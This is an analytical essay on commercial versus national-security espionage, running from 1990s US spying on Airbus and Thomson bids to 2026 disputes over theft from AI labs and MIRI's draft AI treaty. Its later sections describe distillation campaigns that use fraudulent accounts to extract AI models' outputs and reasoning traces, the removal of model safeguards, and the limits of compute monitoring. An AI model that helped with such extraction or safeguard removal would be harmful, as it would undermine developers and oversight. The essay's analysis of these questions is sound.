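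Part of the objection is that the distinction between commercial and national-security espionage suits the country that drew it. The United States had leading technology companies and a very capable signals intelligence agency, so it lost little by giving up commercial theft and kept the kind of spying it did best. That explains why other governments distrust the distinction, but it does not show that it is wrong. When a foreign intelligence agency breaks into a company but keeps the stolen secrets to itself, the company does not have to compete against its own designs.

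A more serious difficulty is that the American government decides for itself whether it has kept the rule. The order lets the president add objectives to the list, and the Director of National Intelligence need not publish an addition if the president decides that publishing it would endanger national security. A foreign company cannot know which objective an agency had in mind, or whether that objective is on the public list.

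The order contains internal checks. Before the Director presents intelligence priorities to the president, the Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the Director's own office must assess whether they are likely to lead to collection for a forbidden purpose, including commercial advantage. The Director can disagree, but must then show the president both opinions. Agencies must also look first for less intrusive sources and record why they considered the collection necessary. These duties could restrain an official who wanted to do a favour for an American company. But the officer reviews general priorities, not each break-in, and everyone involved works for the US government.

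The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the most independent overseer, is a federal body that reviews how agencies carry out the order. The Trump administration removed members of the board in 2025. According to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic Data Transfers* (2025), a federal court ordered the reinstatement of two of them on 21 May, but an appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July. The board deals mainly with privacy, so even at full strength it would offer little protection to a foreign manufacturer worried about its source code.

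China has since made similar accusations against the United States. In December 2024 CNCERT, the country's cyber emergency response centre, accused an American intelligence agency of attacking two Chinese technology organisations and stealing trade secrets. CNCERT did not name the organisations, but said that one worked on advanced materials and the other on energy and digital technology. It did not allege in its announcement that an American company had received the files. Even if the accusation is true, it does not show that the United States broke its own rule, because advanced materials have many military uses and the order permits the theft of trade secrets for national security. American accusations against China have often also lacked the claim that a company received the stolen files. China has less need to make that claim, because Xi had treated unauthorised hacking as wrong whatever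 its purpose.

In June 2025 Trump weakened the official American reply. When a Fox News interviewer mentioned Chinese hacking of American telecommunications and theft of intellectual property, Trump suggested that the United States did similar things to China and that this was how the world worked. The interviewer had raised several grievances together, so Trump's answer does not establish that American agencies steal secrets for American companies. He may have meant only that both countries hack each other's networks, which Clapper had said in 2015. But he did not draw the distinction that Obama had drawn for Xi in The Hague. The ban on spying to help American companies also depends on an executive order, which any president can revoke.

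## Spying on companies to catch rule-breaking

Obama's 2014 directive did not count spying to identify trade or sanctions violations as seeking a competitive advantage. American agencies had been doing something similar for two decades. In the early 1990s they intercepted the communications of foreign companies bidding for large contracts, and American officials told the governments awarding the contracts that the companies were paying bribes. American firms then won the contracts. These cases are closer to treaty verification than the Huawei operation is, because the United States was checking whether private firms were breaking a rule.

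### Woolsey's defence

At a briefing for foreign journalists in March 2000, James Woolsey, who ran the CIA from 1993 to 1995, defended spying on companies to catch rule-breaking. Many Europeans were angry at the time about Echelon, a system for intercepting international communications that the United States operated with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The British journalist Duncan Campbell had told the European Parliament in a 1999 report that the five countries were using it for industrial espionage.

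According to the transcript *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies* (Woolsey, 2000), the United States stole secrets from foreign companies to learn who was evading sanctions, who was secretly selling dual-use goods that could help to make weapons of mass destruction, and who was paying bribes. When an agency discovered a bribe, it told the State Department. An ambassador or a more senior official then told the government awarding the contract that Washington knew. That government might then award the contract on merit or split it between the bidders. Nobody told the American competitor, so it could win without knowing why.

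Woolsey reserved the term "industrial espionage" for spying "for the direct benefit of an industry", so he did not think it applied to spying on companies over bribery. Ten days later, in the *Wall Street Journal*, he told Europeans more bluntly that "we have spied on you because you bribe". The article, reproduced in *Ex-CIA chief on Echelon* (McCullagh, 2000), also claimed that most European technology was not worth stealing and that several European countries still let companies deduct bribes from their taxes. American companies, by contrast, had to obey the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials.

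This defence depends on the purpose of the spying and on who receives the information. It does not deny that American companies gained.

### Saudi Arabia and Brazil

The practice seems to have begun by accident. Randall Fort, a former State Department intelligence official, said that the NSA was monitoring communications about a $500 million power plant in Syria for other reasons when it found that Japanese bidders were paying bribes. American officials warned Syria, and an American company got the contract. After that, Fort said, officials instructed the agencies to look for such cases. Campbell collected Fort's remarks and many of the American press reports in *COMINT Impact on International Trade* (Telepolis, 2001), a paper for the European Parliament.

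Campbell and Woolsey argued about two cases, both from 1994. In one, the European consortium Airbus was competing for a $6 billion Saudi order for passenger jets. According to a *Baltimore Sun* report that Campbell quotes, the NSA intercepted all the faxes and telephone calls between Airbus, the Saudi national airline and the Saudi government from a commercial satellite, and found that Airbus agents were offering bribes to a Saudi official. *A Suspicious Eye on U.S. 'Big Ears'* (Drozdiak, 2000) reports that Clinton administration officials have acknowledged urging Saudi Arabia to break the deal with Airbus. Airbus's American rivals, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, divided the order.

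The French company Thomson-CSF and the American missile maker Raytheon were competing for a contract worth about $1.4 billion to build a radar network over the Brazilian Amazon. The Los Angeles Times' *Radar Network Plan for Amazon Under Fire* (1995) says CIA officials leaked reports to American newspapers that Thomson was bribing members of the selection committee, and that Thomson denied it. Brazil chose Raytheon.

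The United States went further in Brazil than Woolsey described. President Clinton wrote to the Brazilian government urging it to choose Raytheon (the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Pact Latest Clinton Success for U.S. Firms Abroad*, 1994), and his commerce secretary said the result showed the administration "protecting the commercial interests of the United States". If the administration had only wanted an honest competition, it could have asked for new bids, which Woolsey, while still director, had said was the usual demand (The Moscow Times' *CIA Spotlights Bribery*).

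American officials also matched the French financing terms, partly using data that the CIA had gathered, according to a *New York Times* report that Campbell quotes. Matching those terms had nothing to do with bribery. Even if Raytheon never saw a stolen document, the US government used intelligence about a competitor's offer to improve the American one.

It is also doubtful that officials always kept American companies uninformed. When a senator asked John Deutch, Woolsey's successor, how policymakers notified American firms about corrupt practices, he said he thought they were "fairly aggressive in that", but promised a fuller answer later. Loch Johnson, who had worked for a commission on intelligence reform, told the *Baltimore Sun* that a Commerce Department official might advise an executive to improve a bid without explaining why. Neither man was describing the Saudi or Brazilian contract,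 so their remarks weaken Woolsey's general claim more than his account of these two cases.

Woolsey himself said in July 1994, while he was director, that the spying saved American business several billion dollars a year in contracts. He may have meant this as a welcome side effect, but the contracts gave the agency a second reason to continue.

### What the Echelon inquiry could establish

In July 2000 the European Parliament set up a temporary committee to investigate Echelon. Gerhard Schmid, a German member, wrote its report, and Parliament adopted the accompanying resolution on 5 September 2001 by 367 votes to 154, with 34 abstentions (European Parliament, *Echelon interception system*, 2001). The committee considered the existence of the interception system "no longer in doubt". Schmid also examined the claim that the partner countries had used it to give their own companies an advantage,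 and concluded that "no such case has been substantiated" (*Report on the existence of a global system*, 2001).

The committee made almost the same distinction as Washington. It found that interception for state security did not violate European Community law, but that a member state would violate it by helping to gather intelligence for companies.

Schmid compiled the alleged cases from newspapers, magazines, books and earlier studies, and noted that accounts of the same case sometimes differed greatly.

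| Case | One published version | Another published version |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus in Saudi Arabia, 1994 | The NSA wanted to pass information on the order to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | The NSA wanted to uncover bribes |
| Amazon radar network, 1994 | The intelligence agencies uncovered bribes and Clinton complained to Brazil | The NSA passed its findings to Raytheon |
| Enercon, a German maker of wind turbines | The NSA gave technical details to an American firm, which patented them first | An employee of the American firm photographed the turbine |
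| CIA operation against the German economics ministry, 1997 | An agent sought information on high-tech products | An agent asked about trade with Iran, including German firms supplying it |

The evidence for the Saudi and Brazilian cases came mostly from the American press. Telepolis' *Germany, UK breaching human rights with NSA spy link-up* pointed out that the specific accounts of lost European contracts appeared when the Clinton administration wanted to publicise its help to business, and stopped once Europeans became concerned. Officials who wanted credit had reason to exaggerate what the spies had achieved, as well as the bribes that made the intervention look respectable. Campbell observed that the American government had not identified any foreign competitor or bribed official who had been indicted or convicted.

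The Americans did little to help the inquiry. Woolsey gave the committee no specific examples when its members pressed him, and the administration cancelled a meeting with the Advocacy Center, the Commerce Department office that helps American companies win foreign contracts. Schmid assumed that the office had something to hide, but the administration could have cancelled for other reasons.

Minutes from 1994, which Campbell had given the committee, gave Schmid better grounds for suspicion. They show CIA officers attending meetings on trade with Indonesia. Schmid thought one officer wanted to make information about competitors available to companies. But in the lines that Campbell quotes, the officer suggests listing competitors as background in a document marked for official use only, so the officer may have meant the information to stay within the government.

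There is good evidence that the United States listened to the Airbus and Thomson bids, because Woolsey accepted that the agencies had collected intelligence on both companies and argued only about why. Nobody disputes that American firms won the contracts. The bribery allegations rest mainly on the word of American officials, and nobody has proved that the agencies gave the intercepts to Boeing or Raytheon.

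Schmid also rejected the anti-bribery justification in principle. He thought governments could tolerate such spying only if there were no legal means of fighting bribery, and in 1997 the industrial countries had adopted a convention that required its members to make bribing foreign officials a crime. That argument is stronger against later operations, because the convention came into force only in 1999, five years after the Saudi and Brazilian contracts.

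### Suppliers to Libya and Iran

Schmid was much less troubled by spying on companies to enforce embargoes or controls on dual-use goods. He found that the United States was not the only country doing this and that nobody seriously criticised it.

In one case Schmid lists, Germany's Federal Intelligence Service intercepted telephone calls around 1990 and discovered that Siemens and other companies had resumed exporting embargoed technology to Libya. He takes the case from a book by Andreas Förster and classes it as "illegal arms and technology transfer", but does not specify the technology or its military use. The deliveries still went ahead, and he mentions no competitor that gained.

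After a bribery investigation, the buyer still wants aircraft or radar, so if one bidder loses the contract, another wins it. An embargo is supposed to stop the sale altogether. If Germany had halted the exports to Libya, a rival could have benefited only by breaking the same embargo or by selling from a country that did not enforce it. The exports continued, so the case does not show what would have happened if the spying had succeeded. But it suggests that the effect on competition depends on which rule is being broken as well as on the spies' honesty.

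In 1997, the CIA ran an operation at the German economics ministry. In the account that concerns Iran, the agent posed as a diplomat and asked the official responsible for the region about German firms supplying high-tech products to Iran and about loans for exports there. The official alerted the German security authorities, who told the Americans that the operation was unwelcome, and the CIA withdrew the agent. Concern about Iranian weapons proliferation would have been a security purpose by almost any definition, but Germany still objected to a foreign service collecting the information on its territory.

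### Who decides which violations come to light

The most damaging objection to Woolsey's defence is that the United States chose whose bribes to expose, and the best evidence for this comes from Brazil. In November 1995, the year after Thomson lost, a Brazilian police wiretap recorded an aide to President Fernando Henrique Cardoso suggesting that Raytheon's local representative pay off a senator whose committee was reviewing the project. The aide resigned, as did the aeronautics minister, whom critics accused of influence-trafficking in Raytheon's favour. Raytheon called the bribery allegations "absolutely, positively not true", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Big Surveillance Project For the Amazon Jungle Teeters Over Scandals*. Campbell reports that no one was prosecuted.

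The Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1995) reported that the White House nevertheless urged Brazil to approve the project. The White House had treated bribery allegations against Thomson as a reason to intervene against the French bid, but it did not withdraw its support over the allegations around Raytheon. The comparison is limited because the wiretap concerned approval of the project after Raytheon had won, and nothing public shows that American agencies knew of any bribe by Raytheon and kept quiet.

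It is also unclear whether the most deserving bid won. Five of the nine members of the council that recommended Raytheon worked for Esca, a Brazilian software company that became Raytheon's partner and was later dropped from the project for tax fraud. A federal judge suspended Raytheon because he considered the selection tainted, but a higher court overturned his ruling three weeks later, citing the national interest.

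Woolsey could answer that spies had no need to police American companies because American prosecutors already did. He had investigated possible violations of the 1977 law himself as a private lawyer. American law on bribery was stricter than European law in 1994, which makes the spying easier to defend as a way of protecting firms that had to follow it. But Woolsey went too far in saying that American industry "certainly does not succeed" in winning contracts by bribery. In 1999 Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, ranked 19 exporting countries by how willing their companies were to pay bribes, and the United States and Germany shared ninth place. French companies ranked among the more willing, which gives Woolsey some support in the Thomson case.

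According to the Christian Science Monitor opinion article *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans*, French authorities caught American agents paying French officials for information about French sales practices.

The United States also chose which practices to call unfair. In 1992 Robert Gates, Woolsey's predecessor, told Congress that the agencies needed to understand subsidies, lobbying by foreign governments and "unusual commercial deals". Many of those are legal. According to one report that Campbell cites, officials counted a lost contract as a case of bribery whenever the American company had offered a better product at a lower price. That test is loose enough that officials can treat the loss itself as evidence of cheating.

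If Thomson was bribing the committee, Brazil had good reason to want to know, whatever the Americans hoped to gain. But a state that spies only on foreign companies helps its own firms even when every accusation is true. The Brazilian government also had to judge the evidence without a neutral investigator, while the American president was asking it to buy from Raytheon. Schmid's committee suggested exploring World Trade Organization rules that could void contracts won through bribery or industrial espionage. Such rules would at least have applied to American winners too.

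In *Electronic Snoopers Plunder Our Rights*, a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* replying to Woolsey's article, Campbell (2000) argued that an agency can catch a company paying a bribe only by monitoring it routinely, including when it acts lawfully. An agency looking for bribes will therefore also collect prices, negotiating positions and offers of credit. Woolsey conceded at his briefing that officials might use technical information obtained this way for a government purpose such as a trade dispute, though he thought it too minor for anyone to spend time on. American companies can benefit from such material without seeing it. Raytheon, for example, did not need to see the French financing terms once its own government had matched them.

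## Theft from AI labs and how governments classify it

The bids that American agencies intercepted in the 1990s mattered mainly to companies competing for the same contracts, but foreign governments may want the material a frontier AI lab holds as much as its rivals do. In 2026 American officials accused Chinese AI companies of taking such material on a large scale. They described this as theft of property, unfair competition and a threat to national security, often in a single document.

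### What a lab holds

A lab's model weights are its finished product. Someone who copied them would save the cost of training and could remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. In a report of 20 November 2026, written with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing the safeguards from one Chinese model with published weights at a few thousand dollars of computing.

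Training code is the software that turns data and computing power into weights. A thief could use stolen code to build later models, whereas stolen weights go out of date. The training data include text from the internet, as well as exercises and worked answers that a lab may have paid people to write. Research results show which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, which can save a competitor a great deal of money by helping it avoid the same failures.

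An AI lab's models, training code and research results can all be trade secrets if the lab takes steps to protect them. They are also strategic assets, because a model that writes commercial software may also be able to find weaknesses in a foreign government's network. A defence ministry might want the training code for its own systems, or the research results to judge how far ahead the other country is. Neither use is meant to help a company, although a company would want the same files.

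According to CNN, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September that hackers with a range of motives were increasingly targeting AI models and source code. The first person convicted in the United States on AI-related economic espionage charges was an employee, not an outside hacker.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) that Google had intended some of the chip designs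 to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In late 2023 he applied to a Shanghai talent plan, a government programme for attracting experts, and wrote that he wanted to help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

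Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, and a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. Under American law, economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Despite its name, the offence is therefore quite different from the commercial espionage covered by the 2015 understanding.

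On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The talent-plan application came later that year, which probably made it weaker evidence. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought it too low. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

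After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". The US Attorney in San Francisco spoke of foreign interests seeking "an unfair competitive advantage while putting our national security at risk". Unless the appeal succeeds, American law treats the theft as a crime Ding committed for his own business. The 2015 understanding would be hard to apply because it covers only hacking, and Ding copied files that his job let him open.

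### Sanctions without a spy

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and its seed investor, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, along with three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department did not need a link to the Chinese government, because it acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires the theft to pose a significant threat to American "national security, foreign policy, or economic health or financial stability", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023).

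Any one of those threats is enough, so officials can sanction a thief without deciding whether the theft was commercial or served national security. The Act also covers theft without hacking. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* warns that a foreign company might face sanctions over secrets that a new employee brings from a former employer. Once the Act applies, the president must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties, which include freezing assets and cutting off bank loans.

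The Act's first use, in February 2026, concerned trade secrets that Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, had sold to Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools. The secrets were programs for attacking software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and his employer reportedly meant them only for the United States and certain allies. Williams received 87 months in prison, about seven times Ding's sentence. The comparison with frontier labs is imperfect because they also sell to the public, but the case shows that a company's trade secrets can also be weapons for a state.

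### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, so that it learns to produce similar answers. The distiller can do this through an account, without breaking in to copy the stronger model's weights. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its own large models to make the cheaper Gemini Flash series, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The technique cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), but it can pass on selected skills cheaply.

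On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of other models' answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
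| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the coordination of software tools |

The developers allegedly bought access from proxy services, which resell accounts under false names. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request could look like any other user's, so Anthropic searched for tens of thousands of near-identical requests aimed at the same ability. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

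Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. The public cannot check this evidence, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. It has also long supported limits on chip exports to China, and argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthened the case for those limits. But other companies made similar complaints. Mahmood's written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a February OpenAI memo that accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "distillation attacks".

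In a letter to a Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* noted. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the totals may overlap.

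It is harder to say whether any of this is theft. A lab sells its model's answers to anyone who accepts its terms, so an ordinary answer is hardly a secret, and a customer who breaks the terms breaches a contract but does not necessarily steal anything. The labs have a better case when the customer used a false identity, because the American sanctions order of April 2015 counts taking something under false pretences as misappropriation. They also have a better case over reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer. OpenAI withholds some of this working, and said it had disrupted an attempt to extract it, partly by people associated with Moonshot (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)).

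The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which American export law allowed. OpenAI later suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. In such a case, the only alleged wrong is how a paying customer used the answers.

The purpose and recipients of distillation are clearer than those of the earlier intrusions. If Anthropic's attributions are right, companies collected the material themselves to train competing models. In the APT10 case, American prosecutors named no company that received the files. But distillation involves no break-in, and the Chinese government's role in it is uncertain.

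### Washington's response

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share information with American labs and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and let the president freeze their assets. Within days the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

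In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, after speculation that Moonshot had used American models to train its Kimi K3. He wrote on X that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert distillation campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. His wording implied that some distillation is not theft, but he did not say where the line lay.

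The available laws help explain why officials talk so much about security. The 2022 Act and the trade-secret clauses of the 2015 order apply only to trade secrets, and a model's ordinary answers may not qualify. A president can also declare an emergency over a foreign threat and freeze assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the 2015 order. The *Just Security* analysis recommends starting with the Entity List and working towards a sanctions programme for distillation under the emergency law. Such a programme would be based on the danger to the United States, so the Treasury would not have to argue that the answers were secret.

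The FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory on 8 September alleging that six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. The targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology.

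The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), and CyberScoop reported their view that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Awareness alone does not amount to "knowingly support", the wording of the 2015 pledge. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But American labs distil models too, and a government can promote the technique without promoting the use of false accounts.

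By mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu was already on the list. The department instead restricted access to computing power. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, certain overseas data centres need a licence to give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of advanced computing.

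There is dispute over how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese developers' models. In the spring, *Just Security* wrote that the public record did not show how central it was to any particular lab. In September, the agencies called it "the critical core" of the companies' model development, and in November the House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Moonshot has denied this about Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

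A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, partly because the labs' safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This may be the best evidence for the American view. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that such safeguards mainly affect post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model for particular tasks. He expected the limits on computing to do more harm to the large initial training runs behind flagship models. Distillation therefore seems to have mattered commercially, but a delay reported by an anonymous source is not enough to tell how much.

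### Property, competition and security

Officials seldom described the conduct in just one way. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, Kratsios argued that distillation let foreign companies release products that seemed comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost, and that it also let them strip out security protocols. The table compares his memo with other American texts from 2026.

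| Text | Property | Competition | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department on Ding, January | "trade secrets" | "unfair competitive advantage" | "putting our national security at risk" |
| Kratsios's memo, April | "proprietary information" | Cheap rival products | Models without security protocols |
| House bill, April | "Theft" in its title | Study of the economic consequences | "a threat to the national security and foreign policy interests" of the United States |
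| Joint advisory, September | "restricted proprietary functionalities" | Chinese companies save money and reach the market sooner | Published by the NSA, FBI and CISA |
| House committees, November | "stolen intelligence" | Prices that American developers struggle to match | Chinese models with growing cyber capabilities |

American policy had long distinguished espionage by the spy's purpose, but the security argument in these texts rests mainly on consequences. Anthropic made the fullest version of this argument in February, warning that distilled models were unlikely to keep their safeguards and that foreign labs could feed them into military and surveillance systems. A company that distils a model only to sell a cheaper chatbot may still produce something an army later uses. On this reasoning, officials have no reason to choose between calling a theft commercial and calling it a national-security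 matter, because a theft committed for commercial reasons can still affect national security.

The 2015 understanding has played little visible part in the dispute. The Justice Department did not mention it when announcing Ding's conviction, nor did Anthropic in its February post. It is also absent from *Just Security*'s account of the memo and the bill and from CNN's account of the advisory. Rosenstein, Pompeo and Nielsen, by contrast, relied on it when they accused China over APT10 in 2018.

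American officials probably leave out the 2015 pledge partly because it binds governments, while the accusations of 2026 are mostly against companies. To invoke it, they would have to show that Beijing supported the campaigns and that buying a model's answers can be "theft". Sanctions law does not require them to show the first and, where it rests on security, may not require the second. Leaving out the pledge still has a drawback, because its purpose clause was written for theft that helps companies compete, and distillation fits that description better than most of the break-ins that Washington has cited against China.

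### China's replies

China has denied most of these accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September an embassy spokesperson described American "hyping" of distillation as an attack on China's progress in AI, and Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry attributed that progress to self-reliance. After the October sanctions, the Commerce Ministry said that China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

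Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. In July, at talks in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official who described the exchange to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. China had long taken a similar position on hacking.

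On 26 October, a week after the sanctions over Ding's files, the Commerce Ministry published draft rules on protecting Chinese trade secrets. Under the rules, the ministry could bar foreign offenders from investing in China, trading with it or sending staff there if the infringement posed a "real threat" to China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes the draft as a sign that Beijing increasingly regards technological innovation as a strategic national asset. Like the American Act, the draft makes harm to the nation the test for punishing the theft of a company's secrets. Each government could therefore punish the other's spies for taking commercial information without admitting that its own spies had done wrong by taking it for security reasons.

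### How close the labs are to their governments

The House committees wrote that Chinese AI developers "increasingly" answer to Beijing. They cited state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, which help the leading developers sustain heavy losses while charging low prices. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are also on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, and state funding does not prove that the state ordered any particular campaign. But state funding does make it hard to tell whether material that reaches such a developer has gone to a company or to the government.

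American labs are tied to their government in a different way, through restrictions on access to their models. In June the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos, two models known for their advanced cyber capabilities. The Atlantic Council described this as an attempt to use export controls to keep frontier models from adversaries, as Washington had done with semiconductors. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has also considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

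American agencies also work with the labs directly. Anthropic passes technical signs of distillation to "relevant authorities", and Kratsios promised that the government would tell labs what it knew about the people targeting them. Firms that do business with the government must follow the Pentagon's list in their own dealings. The NSA, which once copied Huawei's source code, has warned American companies that foreigners are extracting the abilities of their models.

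A foreign intelligence service could use these ties to justify hacking an American lab. The NSA hacked Huawei partly to learn about the Chinese state, and a foreign agency could apply the same reasoning to a lab that exchanges intelligence with the NSA and whose products the Commerce Department can withdraw from sale. It could also point out that American officials themselves say the theft of these models endangers national security. Those statements would make it hard for the US government to argue that a foreign government could want the models only to help its companies.

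The argument has limits. Anthropic obeyed a government directive, as an exporter of machine tools would have to, but being regulated does not make a company part of the government. American labs still compete with one another for customers and investors. The 2015 wording also makes no exception for companies close to their governments. It would clearly cover a Chinese agency that gave an American lab's model weights to Alibaba so that Alibaba could sell a better model, regardless of how many officials the American lab had advised.

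Ties between the state and AI companies blur the line between commercial and national-security espionage most when the stolen material is used. A military that stole weights or training code would need people able to run and improve the model, and in China many of them work for commercial developers with state backing. If an agency asked such a developer for help, the developer would gain knowledge it could use in its own products, as a vaccine manufacturer could after a pandemic. The agency could avoid this by keeping the files in a government laboratory and barring the staff from commercial work, but a foreign government would find it very hard to confirm that the agency had done so.

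## What AI treaty proposals would collect about private labs

A treaty that limited AI development would give governments a new reason to look inside one another's labs. No such treaty exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with notes on each of its fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. They think such a system might well kill everyone, and they accept that governments are not yet willing to sign the treaty.

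The draft would put an Executive Council of the United States and China in charge, with each country holding a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and keep records.

### Limits on computing

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training measures the size of a run. Some leading models had exceeded this limit by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Companies could keep using models they had already trained, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to refine them.

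To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A person with fewer chips could reach the monitored range without telling anyone, but would find it impractical to reach the banned range.

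Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of the type, quantity, location and serial numbers of its chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would then watch the facilities with cameras and measure their power use, heat and network traffic. A competitor could use this information to estimate how much computing power a lab has, but could not build a model from it.

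Proving what the chips have been doing is harder. In an earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubted that power readings and similar measurements would expose a government determined to cheat. They thought the readings might be enough if inspectors also had temporary access to the code. Inspectors could instead rerun a sample of a data centre's declared jobs, but they would need a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak the jobs' contents, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order".

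They preferred to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only short pieces of text. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could therefore answer questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could check the connection without seeing any code. Secure processors attached to the chips might also confirm that a chip was doing its declared work without revealing what the work was.

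Most of these techniques need years of development. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace them in the meantime, so a treaty signed soon would probably expose more of a lab's business than one signed after the techniques were ready.

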